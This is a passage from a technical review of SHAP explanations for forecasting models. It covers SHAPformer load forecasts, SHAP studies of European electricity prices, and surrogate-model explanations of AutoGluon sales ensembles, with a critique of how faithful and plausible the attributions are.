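4. **Divide the credit in two stages.** The software first treats the whole past load as one participant alongside the other six series, and then splits its share among the seven days. The results of this two-stage division are called Owen values.

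The masking works because of how attention calculates its weights. Each piece of information *i* has a score *a<sub>i</sub>*, and its weight is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\exp(a_i)}{\sum_j \exp(a_j)}$$

The weights add up to 1, and the network passes on the weighted average. If the software sets a score to minus infinity, that weight becomes zero and the others increase so that they still add up to 1. Suppose three days have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Removing the first day this way raises the other two weights to 0.6 and 0.4, and nothing from the first day reaches the rest of the network.

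A network trained only on complete inputs might output almost anything when a feature group is missing. During training, SHAPformer therefore hides each group with a probability of 50%, choosing afresh for every example. The training penalises squared errors, so the best forecast from any subset of features is the average load given those features. This makes SHAPformer's attributions close to conditional SHAP values, without the second model that these otherwise require.

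Masking a day of past load also removes that day's calendar and weather data. Hertel and colleagues assume the effect is negligible, because the network uses those data only as context for the load.

### Accuracy and cost

Training with hidden inputs reduces accuracy very little. SHAPformer's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, is 265.9 MW, compared with 263.1 MW for an ordinary Transformer. Both figures are averages over five training runs. In their preprint, Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025) report a standard deviation between runs of over 9 MW for each model, so the 2.8 MW difference means little. Copying the load from a week earlier gives an error of 652.3 MW, and XGBoost, a popular tree-based model, gives 387.0 MW.

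Training does take much longer, at 3.46 hours instead of 0.26. In return, SHAPformer explains a week's forecast in 0.60 seconds.

The researchers explained the ordinary Transformer with sampling methods. One of these, the Permutation Explainer (called PermutationSHAP in the journal version), uses permutation sampling with the marginal rule. They had 2,184 features and used 100 background samples and ten random orders, each run forwards and backwards. With these settings, one explanation needs about 4.4 million model runs and takes 484 seconds. That was too slow for explaining many forecasts, so they used only two orders for their plots.

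The researchers also built a faster grouped sampler, a variant of WindowSHAP. It uses the same 13 groups as SHAPformer and replaces each one as a whole, for example with a complete day of load from the training data. It takes 26,000 model runs and 3.5 seconds. Grouping therefore accounts for most of the gain in speed. It makes the explanation about 137 times faster, and SHAPformer's masking makes it another six times faster. SHAPformer's advantage also shrinks as groups are added, since each new group doubles the number of subsets. On a second dataset, with 14 groups and a larger network, SHAPformer took 21.9 seconds and the grouped sampler took 7.8.

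The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a forecasting network, has a built-in layer that weights its inputs. These weights can be used as importance scores and take 0.03 seconds to obtain. However, the scores do not show whether an input raised or lowered the forecast. They also come in two lists, one for past inputs and one for future inputs, with no clear way to combine them.

### A test with known answers

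Nobody knows the correct attributions for real load data, so Hertel and colleagues generated 120,000 artificial examples from rules they wrote themselves. Each example has a base level, a daily curve, flatter weekends and random holidays that follow the Sunday curve. The month shifts the level slightly, and a temperature-like series multiplies the load. Two further inputs are pure noise.

The table shows how many percentage points each method's importance shares were from the known shares on average. A group's share is the sum of its absolute SHAP values over many forecasts, as a percentage of the total for all groups. The last column shows how much the shares varied across five training runs on the real load data.

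| Method | Error in importance (artificial data) | Credit to pure noise | Variation after retraining (real data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPformer | 1.64 | almost none | 1.60 |
| Grouped sampler | 5.41 | some | 0.40 |
| Permutation Explainer | 7.98 | almost none | 0.75 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | 8.04 | some | 5.57 |
| KernelSHAP | 11.09 | some | 0.50 |

SHAPformer came closest by a wide margin, and its attributions for individual forecasts were also the most accurate. But its importance shares changed more after retraining than those of the sampling methods. A variation of 1.6 points would not affect a dominant input, but it could reorder inputs with similar shares.

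SHAPformer also understated the month's importance. Hertel and colleagues suggest that the month's effect was too small to stand out from the noise. The training procedure may also have contributed. In the artificial data, the month shifts both weeks by the same amount, so the model can largely infer its effect from even one day of past load. The month is therefore useful mainly when all seven days are hidden, which happens in only one of 128 training examples if the software hides each day independently.

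Yet these rare cases strongly influence the explanation. The month comes before the past load in half of all orders, so half the weight in the month's SHAP value is on forecasts made without past load. The same is true of every other calendar and weather input. Before relying on these attributions, an auditor could check how accurate SHAPformer is without past load.

The benchmark needs some care because its "known" importances are also SHAP values. The researchers applied the Permutation Explainer to the program that generated the data. For each subset of inputs, they redrew the inputs outside it 1,000 times, generated the load again each time and averaged the results. They kept fixed anything that the known inputs would reveal, such as the previous week's calendar and daily curves when the past load was known.

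This rule makes the benchmark close to conditional SHAP, which is only one of the defensible approaches when inputs are correlated. For the model that copied the latest of two readings, marginal SHAP correctly gave the earlier reading no credit. This kind of benchmark would have set the correct value at 0.9 and counted the difference as an error. The Permutation Explainer's 7.98 points may therefore include differences in how credit is defined as well as mistakes. Hertel and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation can be true to a model and still deviate from their benchmark. The test is good evidence that SHAPformer learned the dependencies in the artificial data, but weaker evidence that the other methods misdescribed the ordinary Transformer.

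### Two rankings for the same grid

On the TransnetBW data, SHAPformer ranks past load first, followed by the day of the week and the hour. Month, temperature and holidays have smaller shares of similar size, and precipitation has almost none. For the ordinary Transformer, the Permutation Explainer and the grouped sampler both emphasise the hour and the day of the week and assign much less importance to past load. The Temporal Fusion Transformer ranks load highest among past inputs, and hour, temperature and day of the week highest among future inputs.

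The two networks may work differently. SHAPformer had to learn to forecast both from past load without calendar data and from calendar data without past load. The ordinary Transformer always had both, so it could learn to rely on any combination of them. Relying mainly on either input can work well, because last week's load already contains the daily and weekly rhythm. Hertel and colleagues interpret the disagreement as a sign that models of similar accuracy can rely on different inputs.

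But the methods could also disagree about a single network. Suppose a subset contains the past load but not the day of the week. SHAPformer can infer the day from the weekend dip in the load, so it credits past load. The samplers instead combine the real load with a random calendar, which might place the Sunday dip on a Wednesday. Restoring the correct day then changes the forecast considerably, so the samplers credit the day of the week.

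Two smaller differences may add to this. SHAPformer at first treats the past load as one participant, while the Permutation Explainer treats it as 168. Two random orders also give a noisy estimate, but noise is probably not the main cause, because the grouped sampler used more orders and reached a similar ranking.

Hertel and colleagues used the samplers only on the ordinary Transformer, so their comparison changes the model and the attribution method at the same time. Either change could plausibly account for the different explanations. In the gene experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, credit could spread across correlated inputs through the training or through the attribution method. Running the grouped sampler on SHAPformer would help to separate the two causes. If past load still ranked first, the difference would probably come from the networks. If the hour and the day of the week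 moved to the top, it would more likely come from the rule for absent inputs.

Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer is true to both the model and the data. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) makes the same claim for conditional SHAP in general. The claim has some merit, since all 8,192 forecasts are real outputs of the network and none uses an invented input. However, an operator would use only the forecast made with every input. If a temperature sensor is stuck, an engineer needs to know how the network responds to a wrong temperature, but SHAPformer's attributions show how it responds to a missing one.

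The ranking also depends on which groups the analyst defines. The follow-up study explained day-ahead forecasts from Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, two foundation models (large networks already trained on many other datasets). Past load received 89% of the attribution for Chronos-2 and 87% for TabPFN-TS, but the only other groups were holidays, temperature and sunshine. With no group for the hour or the day of the week, past load probably received much of the credit for daily and weekly patterns.

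An input with a small share of the attribution can still matter for accuracy. Holidays, temperature and sunshine together received only 11% of the attribution in Chronos-2, but when Hertel and colleagues ran the model without them, its average error rose from 156 to 214 MW.

### The December pattern

SHAPformer's month input generally raises the forecast in winter, when demand is high, but lowers it in December. In the explanation for the week from 17 December 2019, the month has a strongly negative attribution, while the holiday flag has a positive one on weekdays. The model thus treats low load as the default in late December and raises the forecast for days that are not holidays. In the forecast from 1 December, the month's attribution is still positive, probably because the previous week was in November.

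The month input has the same value on 3 December, when most factories are running, as on 27 December, when many are closed. It then changes on 1 January, although the holiday period in Baden-Württemberg continues until Epiphany on 6 January. An engineer might therefore suspect that forecasts for the first days of January are too high, and compare them with the actual load. The training data contain only four Decembers, which is another reason to check. A more precise input might help, and the follow-up study suggests adding school holidays.

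### Does a plausible explanation make a forecast more trustworthy?

Hertel and colleagues conclude that the patterns in the load data agree with domain knowledge, "reinforcing confidence in SHAPformer's predictions". An expert in an audit would be tempted to reason the same way. The argument is that a sensible explanation probably describes the model correctly, and that a model with sensible patterns probably forecasts well.

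The first part confuses plausibility with faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and distinguishes this from faithfulness to the model. An explanation can have either property without the other. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that people's prior knowledge is independent of the model. If a model works in a strange way, a faithful explanation of it should look strange, and would therefore score poorly on a test of plausibility.

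The load study shows how easily an explanation can pass such a test. Hertel and colleagues consider it reasonable for a forecasting model to rely on either the calendar or past load. Both rankings are therefore plausible, and domain knowledge cannot show which one describes its model correctly. The December pattern surprised the researchers, but they attributed it to the long holiday season, so it passed as well. According to *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), researchers commonly evaluate explanations by showing a few examples that look reasonable, and many authors consider this insufficient. One alternative is to remove highly ranked inputs and measure how the forecast changes.

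*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, counts plausibility as a desirable quality because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. In *Explainable AI for Energy Systems* (2026), a KIT press release about SHAPformer, Benjamin Schäfer, one of the researchers, gives the example of a system that charges an electric car later than usual. The owner will probably accept the delay more readily if they can see that it avoided high prices. In an audit, though, greater acceptance helps only if the model is right.

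Agreement with domain knowledge is also weak evidence that the model has found the real causes of demand. SHAPformer raises its forecast on cold days, which fits the use of electric heating. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model cannot establish that such a mechanism operates in the real system. A model can predict correctly without working as the real system does. They accept explanations as a source of hypotheses, provided that researchers compare them with established theory or test them on the system itself.

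The second part of the argument, that sensible patterns mean good forecasts, fails in a case from the follow-up study. Chronos-2's forecast for 7 January 2025, the first working day after the Christmas holidays, was too low, although its explanation looked right. The holiday flag raised the forecast because people were returning to work, and the previous day's low load reduced it. Both effects had the right direction but the wrong size, which an engineer could not have known from the plot. Hertel and colleagues found that both foundation models also had difficulty on 23 December and several other days close to public holidays, even though their overall use of the holiday flag agreed with domain knowledge.

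Comparing an explanation with domain knowledge is more informative when the two disagree. If SHAPformer had lowered its forecast on the coldest winter days, an engineer would have had good reason to check for a reversed sign or a mislabelled column. A sensible temperature curve makes such errors less likely, but it is little evidence that the forecast will be accurate on the first working day after a holiday.

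## European electricity prices: when attributions are read as causes

Experts can check a model of electricity prices more closely than a model of load, because the market sets prices by a known rule. In a day-ahead market, generators offer power for each hour of the next day at a price close to their running costs. The market accepts the cheapest offers first until supply meets demand, then pays every accepted generator the highest price it accepted. Suppose customers need 50 GW. Wind and solar farms offer 20 GW at almost no cost, nuclear and lignite plants offer 20 GW at €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and gas plants offer the rest at €80. Gas supplies only a fifth of the power, but every accepted generator receives €80. Another 10 GW of wind would replace the gas, and the price would fall to €30.

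An expert can therefore say in advance how a sensible model should behave. Higher load and gas prices should raise the predicted price, and more wind or solar output should lower it. A gigawatt of wind should have the same effect as a gigawatt of solar, because other plants only have to cover the residual load (load minus wind and solar output). SHAP values describe the model, but when they match this theory, experts can easily mistake them for measurements of the market.

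### One set of forecasters and two models of past prices

Three studies applied SHAP to European prices, and only one of them explains forecasts.

Pesenti and O'Sullivan (2025), in *Explaining deep neural network models for electricity price forecasting with XAI*, trained neural networks to predict all 24 of the next day's prices in Germany, France, Belgium, the Nordic market Nord Pool, and ComEd, a zone in northern Illinois. The inputs were past prices and forecasts of load or generation, from 2012 to 2016. They explained each network on its own training data, so the results show what the network learned but not how it behaves on new days.

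*Understanding electricity prices beyond the merit order principle using explainable AI* (Trebbien, Rydin Gorjão and colleagues, 2022) explains German prices from 2017 to 2019 after the fact, using gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. The inputs are day-ahead forecasts of load, wind and solar, scheduled total generation, cross-border trade, the hourly changes in these quantities, and oil and gas prices. The model can't be run before the auction, because the auction settles cross-border trade and prices at the same time. It explains about 80% of the variation in prices, compared with 66% for a curve based on residual load alone. The 80% is probably slightly too high, because the researchers chose the model's settings by their results on the test data.

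*Analysing drivers and interdependencies in European electricity markets using XAI* (Pesenti and O'Sullivan, 2026) covers 39 bidding zones (areas that each have a single price) from 2023 to 2025. For each zone, a neural network estimates the price in a given hour from the gas price and that hour's actual load and generation in the zone and its neighbours. Actual output is unknown when the auction takes place, and Pesenti and O'Sullivan state that this is "clearly not a forecasting model". The networks' average test error, weighted by each zone's load, is €15.81 per MWh. This is only 3% lower than the €16.29 error of linear regression, whose coefficients an analyst could read directly.

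### Fuel prices, neighbours and past prices

The German model agrees with the theory on the main points. Load, wind and solar are the three most important features, and their effects are roughly linear. The gas price matters more when load is high and wind is low, as expected, since more gas plants are then running. Above 30 GW of wind, the predicted price falls more steeply. Trebbien and colleagues suggest that flexible gas and oil plants have already shut down by then, leaving mostly plants that are hard to turn down.

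The fuel-price curves are harder to interpret. The attribution of the oil price is flat up to about $69 a barrel, then rises and levels off. The attribution of the gas price has a step at about $2.75 per million British thermal units. The direction of both effects could be explained by plants costing more to run when fuel is more expensive. But Trebbien and colleagues point out that the model may instead be using fuel prices to identify particular periods. Oil and electricity were both expensive in late 2018, whereas in mid-2019 oil was above the $69 threshold and electricity stayed cheap. The researchers had already left out the price of carbon permits because it rose almost steadily, which let the model memorise the training data.

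Their test may not fully expose this shortcut. They shuffled whole weeks before splitting the data into training and test sets, so many test weeks are close to training weeks with similar fuel prices. Testing on a later year would be stricter.

In the 39-zone study, neighbouring zones account for an average of 61% of the attribution, the zone itself for 21% and the gas price for 18%. The neighbours' share is highest in the southernmost Swedish zone, at 83%, where the cables to other zones can carry about three times the average load. In Spain, the cables can carry 29% of the average load and the neighbours' share is 34%. Across all zones, the correlation between cable capacity and the neighbours' share is 0.48, which supports the idea that the models have learned real links between markets. Shared weather and demand could also contribute, since sunshine in Germany helps predict sunshine in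 Austria whether or not power flows between them.

The last available price is the most important single feature for the 2025 forecasters in all five markets. When forecasting much of the next day, the networks rely more on the previous day's late-evening price than on its price at the same hour. A past price already reflects the load and weather of its own day, so this ranking does not show that load and weather matter little.

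Bicen and Hammad (2026), in *Parameters Overshadowed by Price Lags*, measured this effect in Texas. They trained one model on load, weather and calendar features and another that also received past prices. Adding past prices cut the test error from 14.1 to 6.39. They then compared the features by permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much the error grows. In normal hours, load's share of the total importance fell by 68%, the calendar's by 58% and the weather's by 43%. Part of this fall occurs because the shares must add up to 100%, so any share that past prices take must come from the other features. Both models were trained on the same market, so a low ranking for load in a forecaster that uses past prices is poor evidence that load has little influence on prices.

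Past prices slightly increased the error in the 112 hours of 2024 with extreme prices. An auditor who looked only at a ranking for ordinary hours would miss this.

### Adding up the attributions in a group

The combined model of all 39 zones has 364 features, too many for one plot, so Pesenti and O'Sullivan add up the SHAP values within groups such as "solar output in all zones", which they call super-features. The totals depend on whether one takes absolute values before or after adding.

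Suppose a group contains two features with attributions of +8 and −7 for the same forecast. Summing their absolute values gives the group a score of 15, while adding the signed values first gives 1. Another group with attributions of +5 and +4 scores 9 either way, so the choice of method determines which group ranks higher.

The same thing happens in the 39-zone study. The table shows average attributions in euros per MWh:

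| Group | Absolute values summed | Netted within each hour first |
|---|---|---|
| Hydro | 14.93 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Load | 11.15 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Solar | 10.09 | 9.42 |
| Wind | 10.09 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Gas-fired generation | 9.04 | 5.5 to 6.5 |
| Gas price | 8.11 | 8.11 |
| Nuclear | 3.73 | 2.11 |
| Other fossil fuels | 2.81 | 1.42 |

Netting moves solar from joint third to first and load from second to sixth. Pesenti and O'Sullivan prefer the netted ranking because summing absolute values can overstate groups whose members offset each other. This is reasonable for describing a group's overall effect on the predicted price. However, they calculate the 61% for neighbours by netting the features within each neighbouring zone and then summing the absolute values across zones, so if one neighbour raises the price estimate while another lowers it, both still count in full.

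Netting can also hide large opposing attributions that an auditor should see. At prices around $100 in the ComEd forecaster, load forecasts for the wider region receive average attributions of +96 for the later hours of the day, −58 for the early hours and −40 for the previous day. These sum to −2, which looks negligible. But if one of these inputs were wrong, the others might no longer cancel it, as in the earlier example of two meters with attributions of −10 and +12. Pesenti and O'Sullivan themselves ask how this model can produce individual SHAP values of several hundred dollars. Plotting both totals would reveal the problem.

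*groupShapley* (2021) also shows that the sum of the SHAP values in a group, which it calls "post-grouped", generally differs from the value obtained by treating the group as a single participant in the Shapley calculation. When all solar features form one group, the software reveals or replaces them together, so it never combines sunshine in one zone with darkness in a neighbouring zone.

### Why solar leads in one study and wind in another

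Solar supplied about 10% of the power in the 39 zones but has the largest netted attribution of any source. Nuclear supplied 24% and has one of the smallest. This can happen because SHAP values measure departures from the average prediction, so a plant that always produced the same amount would receive zero, however much it produced. Nuclear output is fairly steady, while solar output changes greatly between night and noon.

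The earlier German study found that wind affected prices more than solar did. Several differences between the studies could explain this.

The two studies define importance differently. Trebbien and colleagues compared slopes, meaning how much the predicted price changes for each extra unit of output. Pesenti and O'Sullivan compared average attributions, which also depend on how much output varies. Suppose an extra gigawatt of wind lowers the predicted price by €1.20 and an extra gigawatt of solar lowers it by €1.00. If wind output is typically 5 GW from its average and solar output 10 GW, their average attributions are €6 and €10. Solar then ranks first by average attribution, even though wind has the stronger effect per gigawatt.

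Solar leads wind only when one combines many zones and nets the result. Before netting, the two are tied at €10.09. Netting removes about 40% of wind's total but only 7% of solar's. Sunny weather tends to cover large parts of Europe at once, whereas one zone can be windy while another is calm. The German model has a single wind feature, so there is nothing to net.

Pesenti and O'Sullivan report that wind and solar receive much lower attributions in their tree-based comparison models than in their neural networks. The tree-based models minimise squared errors, while the neural networks minimise absolute errors. The German study also used trees and squared errors.

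The German model's features include forecasts of wind and solar output, which traders could see before the auction. The 39-zone model uses actual wind and solar output instead. It also uses the output of hydro and gas plants, which adjust to wind and solar generation, so SHAP may attribute some of the effect of wind and solar to hydro and gas.

The market changed between 2017 and 2025. *Do we actually understand the impact of renewables on electricity prices?* (Cacciarelli, Pinson and colleagues, 2025) found that the effects of both wind and solar on British prices grew between 2018 and 2024.

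Trebbien and colleagues offer explanations based on the market. Many solar panels are on customers' premises, where they act like a reduction in load, and small installations receive fixed payments whatever the market price. Wind farms are concentrated in the north, and the rules encourage their operators to sell at market prices. These hypotheses are plausible, but the slopes alone are not enough to test them. It would be fairer to train the same type of model on German data from both periods and report slopes as well as average attributions.

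### Did the software compute conditional SHAP?

The meaning of solar's €9.42 also depends on how the software filled in absent features. Pesenti and O'Sullivan state in both papers that they use conditional expectations, which would make their results conditional SHAP values. They estimated these values with a sampling method by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, as implemented in the SHAP library.

The library's documentation does not support that label. According to SHAP's page on this method, it works "under the assumption of feature independence" and replaces missing features with values from the background data, which is the marginal rule. The survey by Chen and colleagues also lists the method as marginal. The software named in the 2026 paper therefore computes marginal SHAP in its standard form. The paper does not name the exact function or link to the analysis code, so readers cannot rule out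 from the paper alone that the researchers modified it.

The 2025 paper aims to explain the models rather than the data, "hence we use conditional expectation". But one of the two sources it cites, the study by Chen, Janizek and colleagues, recommends the marginal rule for that aim. If the researchers ran the software in its standard form, they probably computed the marginal version, which suited their purpose, and mislabelled it as conditional.

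The label affects how to read solar's €9.42. Under the marginal rule, it describes how the networks respond to the solar inputs themselves, while under the conditional rule it would also depend on inputs that usually vary with solar output, such as load.

### Use, prediction and cause

"Solar is the most important source" could mean that the model uses solar output, that solar output helps predict the price, or that more solar power would change the price. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) warn that importance measures have different interpretations, so an analyst has to choose a measure that fits the question.

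An auditor can show that a model uses solar output by changing that input and checking whether the prediction changes. Marginal SHAP does this systematically. If the 39-zone study used the marginal rule, its results are good evidence that the networks respond strongly to solar output.

SHAP values are calculated without comparing predictions with actual prices, so they cannot show whether solar output helps to predict prices. The direct test is to train the model with and without solar data and compare the errors on later days, as Bicen and Hammad did for past prices. For a forecasting model, the test should use a solar forecast, because measured output is not available when the prediction is made. A small difference in error would not prove that the original model ignores solar, since the hour, month and temperature might supply much of the same information. *Null importance* (2026) similarly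 distinguishes features that improve a prediction from features that are functionally necessary, and argues that disagreement between importance methods can be informative because the methods may measure different things.

An attribution doesn't show whether more solar power would change the price, because an input can predict the price well when the price affects the input. In the 39-zone model, high output from hydro reservoirs raises the predicted price because operators release water when prices are high. Someone who read the attribution as a cause would conclude that releasing more water makes electricity more expensive, although extra supply should lower the price. Hydro is even the most important group of inputs in one Danish zone that has no hydropower. Pesenti and O'Sullivan attribute this to the influence of German and Norwegian hydro across the border, but the network may also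 be using foreign hydro output as a sign that prices in the region are high.

A third factor can also affect both solar output and prices. Dillon and colleagues describe a method called double machine learning that tries to remove such influences. Applied to solar power, it has three steps:

1. Predict solar output from the other factors, such as the hour, season and load.
2. Predict the price from the same factors.
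3. Test whether the part of solar output that the first model could not predict is related to the part of the price that the second could not predict.

Cacciarelli and colleagues used a version of this method on British data from 2018 to 2024. After accounting for load, gas and carbon prices, time of day, time of year, installed capacity and other factors, they found that more solar lowers the price at every level they observed. The raw data might suggest the opposite, because average prices are higher when solar supplies around 5% of power than at neighbouring levels. The adjusted reduction is as large as £9 per MWh for each extra gigawatt-hour when there is very little solar, and it shrinks quickly as solar's share grows. For wind, the reduction reaches £7 at low levels, almost disappears when wind supplies 20–30% of power, and then grows again. The researchers suggest that it almost disappears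 because many gas plants with similar costs compete in that range, so replacing one with another barely changes the price.

These estimates support the direction of the SHAP results for wind and solar, but they measure something different. In the 39-zone model, solar lowers the predicted price by as much as €60 in the sunniest hours, relative to the model's average prediction. The British figures estimate how one more gigawatt-hour would change the price in otherwise similar conditions. They are reliable only if the researchers accounted for every important common cause, which nobody can confirm from the data. They also assume the existing power plants, so they don't show what prices would be if years of solar construction led other plants to close.

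## An ensemble forecaster explained through a simpler stand-in model

The load and price studies applied SHAP to the models that made the predictions. When a model is too slow or complicated for that, analysts sometimes train a simpler model, called a stand-in or surrogate, to imitate it and apply SHAP to that instead. The resulting SHAP values can be exact for the stand-in but wrong about the original, which is the model an auditor wants to check.

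### Why explain an ensemble indirectly?

*Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Zhao and Ma, 2025) explains sales forecasts from AutoGluon, a program that automatically trains many forecasting models and combines them. These can include classical statistical models, neural networks and foundation models such as Chronos.

TreeSHAP cannot explain this ensemble because it includes models other than decision trees. KernelSHAP could, but it would be slow because every model in the ensemble would have to run for each forecast it uses. Zhao and Ma first tried permutation importance on the ensemble and got unstable, inconsistent results.

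The ensemble's raw inputs are also a poor basis for an explanation. A sales forecasting model typically takes a long series of past daily sales as input, and a planner learns little from the fact that sales 43 days ago added two units to the forecast. The planner can more easily compare features such as "sales have risen for a month" or "it is a Saturday" with what they know. A stand-in model can use such features even if the ensemble does not.

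### How the AutoGluon study built its stand-in

The data come from the M5 forecasting competition and cover daily sales at ten Walmart stores over 1,941 days. Zhao and Ma used total sales for each department in each store, which gave 70 series. They trained AutoGluon on the first 1,913 days and forecast the last 28. The explanation then takes four steps:

1. **Put the forecasts on a common scale.** For each series, subtract its average past sales from AutoGluon's forecast and divide by the standard deviation.
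2. **Build readable features.** These include the month and day of the week, a few important lags, averages and other statistics over recent periods, percentage changes, trend, season and the age of the series. Zhao and Ma deliberately kept the number of lags small so that they would not dilute the attributions.
3. **Train the stand-in.** LightGBM, a fast type of boosted tree model, learns to predict AutoGluon's scaled forecast from these features. Its target is the forecast, not the actual sales.
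4. **Explain the stand-in.** TreeSHAP calculates the attributions, and multiplying them by the standard deviation converts them back into units sold.

The scaling matters because SHAP starts from one average for all series. Zhao and Ma give the example of three items that sell about 1,180, 117 and 12 units a week. Their joint average is 436, so without scaling, the attributions for the smallest item would add up to about −424 in a normal week. With scaling, the attributions describe how far the forecast is from the item's own usual level.

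Zhao and Ma compared the two models' forecasts for the 28 test days and found good agreement, with most points close to the line where both forecasts are equal. However, they show this only in plots and give no overall measure of agreement. They also do not state which of AutoGluon's forecasts they used to train the stand-in. This matters because a model usually fits its training period better than it predicts new days, so its forecasts for the training period may follow different patterns from its forecasts for new days.

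### TsSHAP, an earlier version of the idea

*TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) had already described a way to collect suitable training forecasts. The method cuts off the history at an earlier date, has the original model forecast the following period, then moves the cut-off forward and repeats. An XGBoost stand-in learns from these forecasts, each of which covers only days after its cut-off date.

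The user chooses the stand-in's features. The standard set has seven families: lags, lags from the same season in earlier years, statistics over a recent window, statistics over the whole history, dates and times, holidays, and trend. A fashion retailer could add its selling seasons. The stand-in predicts one step ahead and then uses its own forecasts as inputs for later steps. In an explanation of a forecast for ten days ahead, "yesterday's sales" therefore means the stand-in's estimate for day nine.

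Raykar and colleagues tested TsSHAP on simple forecasters whose workings they knew. For one that copies sales from 52 weeks earlier, the explanation gave most of the credit to that lag. For one that averages the last six values, it credited the average of the last six values. These are useful checks, but the stand-in also found such simple models easiest to imitate. The table shows the average percentage difference between each forecaster and its stand-in across five datasets:

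| Forecaster | How it works | Difference from stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | copies the last value | 0–2% |
| Seasonal naive | copies the value from one season ago | 0–7% |
| Moving average | averages the last six values | 1–12% |
| Exponential smoothing | averages past values, with more weight on recent ones | 1–16% |
| Prophet | adds up trend, seasons and holidays | 6–19% |
| XGBoost | adds up many decision trees | 12–21% |

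The imitation was therefore worst for the kind of model that most needs explaining. Raykar and colleagues also calculated a faithfulness score, which measures whether forecasts and attributions change together when the series is slightly altered. The naive forecaster's explanation was correct, but its scores for individual forecasts ranged from 0.27 to 0.87, so a low score is hard to interpret.

When the two models disagree, the base value and attributions add up to the stand-in's forecast, not the one the planner sees. Zhao and Ma describe an optional fix that multiplies all attributions by the same factor so that the total matches AutoGluon's forecast. Suppose the base value is 100 and the stand-in predicts 110, with +15 for the season and −5 for the trend. If AutoGluon predicts 90, the factor is −1, and the attributions become −15 and +5. The plot would show the season lowering the forecast,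 although it raised the stand-in's forecast, which is the only one SHAP explained. Zhao and Ma acknowledge that the fix has no theoretical support. It would be more honest to leave the attributions unchanged and show the remaining −20 as a separate bar labelled "not explained by the stand-in".

### The injected price effect

To test the attributions themselves, Zhao and Ma added an artificial price to the data and changed sales by a known amount whenever that price changed. In their illustration, raising an item's price from $10 to $11 reduces its sales by 10 units. They then retrained the stand-in on the altered data and found a correlation of 0.961 between the SHAP values for price and the true effects.

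This is good evidence that the attributions have the right direction and roughly the right order, but correlation ignores scale. If the true effects are −10, −5, 0 and +5 units and the SHAP values are −2, −1, 0 and +1, the correlation is 1, even though each SHAP value is only a fifth of the true effect. A planner who used those SHAP values to judge a price rise would expect to lose 2 units instead of 10. In the study, the SHAP values and the true effects were on different scales, which Zhao and Ma attribute to the way they constructed the true effects. They could have tested the sizes by also reporting the average error in units sold.

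Differences between departments may also partly explain the correlation. A department with large sales has large price effects, and converting its attributions back into units makes them larger too. If Zhao and Ma pooled all the departments, the correlation could be high even if the attributions ranked price changes within a department less well. Calculating the correlation separately for each department would show whether this happened.

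A more basic problem is that the study does not specify whether AutoGluon was also retrained on the altered data. If it was not, the test shows that TreeSHAP can recover an effect LightGBM has learned, but nothing about AutoGluon. Even if it was, the explanation should be compared with the price effect in AutoGluon's forecasts, not the effect in the sales data. If AutoGluon had learned only half the effect, a faithful explanation would show only that half.

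Zhao and Ma warn against extending the result to all the original features. The test covers the main effect of a single feature, and they describe the attribution of interactions as unresolved. An artificial price is probably also easier to separate from the other inputs than the day of the week is from last week's sales.

### Same forecasts, different reasons

Suppose AutoGluon predicts Saturday's sales mainly from the previous Saturday's sales, while the stand-in uses the day of the week. In ordinary weeks both predict the same peak, and the SHAP explanation attributes the peak to the day of the week. Then a snowstorm closes the store on a Saturday. AutoGluon forecasts low sales for the following Saturday, while the stand-in still forecasts a peak. A planner who had studied the earlier explanations would not have expected this mistake from AutoGluon.

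*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) proves that even a perfect imitation can rely on a different feature from the original model. Its example resembles the case of the two meters that always agree, where the original uses one meter and the imitation uses the other.

They also tested how much this could mislead people. They built a model for bail decisions that used race and gender, then an imitation that used prior jail terms and missed court dates instead. The imitation matched the model's output in 98.2% of cases. In a study with 41 law students, only 9.1% of those who saw the real model trusted it enough to deploy it, compared with 88% of those who saw the imitation. The groups had only about ten people each, and the researchers had designed the imitation to mislead. But a stand-in can also mislead by accident, because it can attribute predictions only to the features it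 is given. If AutoGluon relies on something else, the stand-in attributes that influence to whichever of its own features are correlated with it.

Using LightGBM adds another source of error. In a boosted model, each new tree corrects the errors left by earlier ones. According to *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), this favors whichever of several correlated features the model happens to use first, and SHAP then concentrates the credit on that feature. Retraining with a different random seed can move the credit to another feature with little change in the predictions.

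### Checks that would narrow the gap

The most direct check is to change both models' inputs in the same way and compare the effects on their forecasts. In the snowstorm example, an analyst could replace last Saturday's sales with a very low number, recalculate the stand-in's features and run both models again. If only AutoGluon's forecast falls, the explanation omits something important. Each change requires one extra AutoGluon forecast, so this check is practical even when running SHAP on the ensemble is not.

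Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, used this approach on eleven language models that answered yes-or-no questions. They removed one sentence at a time from the text and measured how each model's confidence changed. For a typical pair of models, one model's confidence explained 72% of the variation in the other's, but the effects of removing sentences on one model explained only 45% of the variation in the effects on the other. These models were not trained to imitate each other, so a good stand-in might do better. The study still shows why agreement on answers and agreement on reasons need separate tests.

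Agreement between the stand-in and the ensemble should also be measured on unusual days. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as agreement over a chosen set of inputs, which can differ from those used to train the stand-in. Average agreement over 28 ordinary days is weak evidence of agreement on holidays, promotions or store closures, when a planner is most likely to want an explanation.

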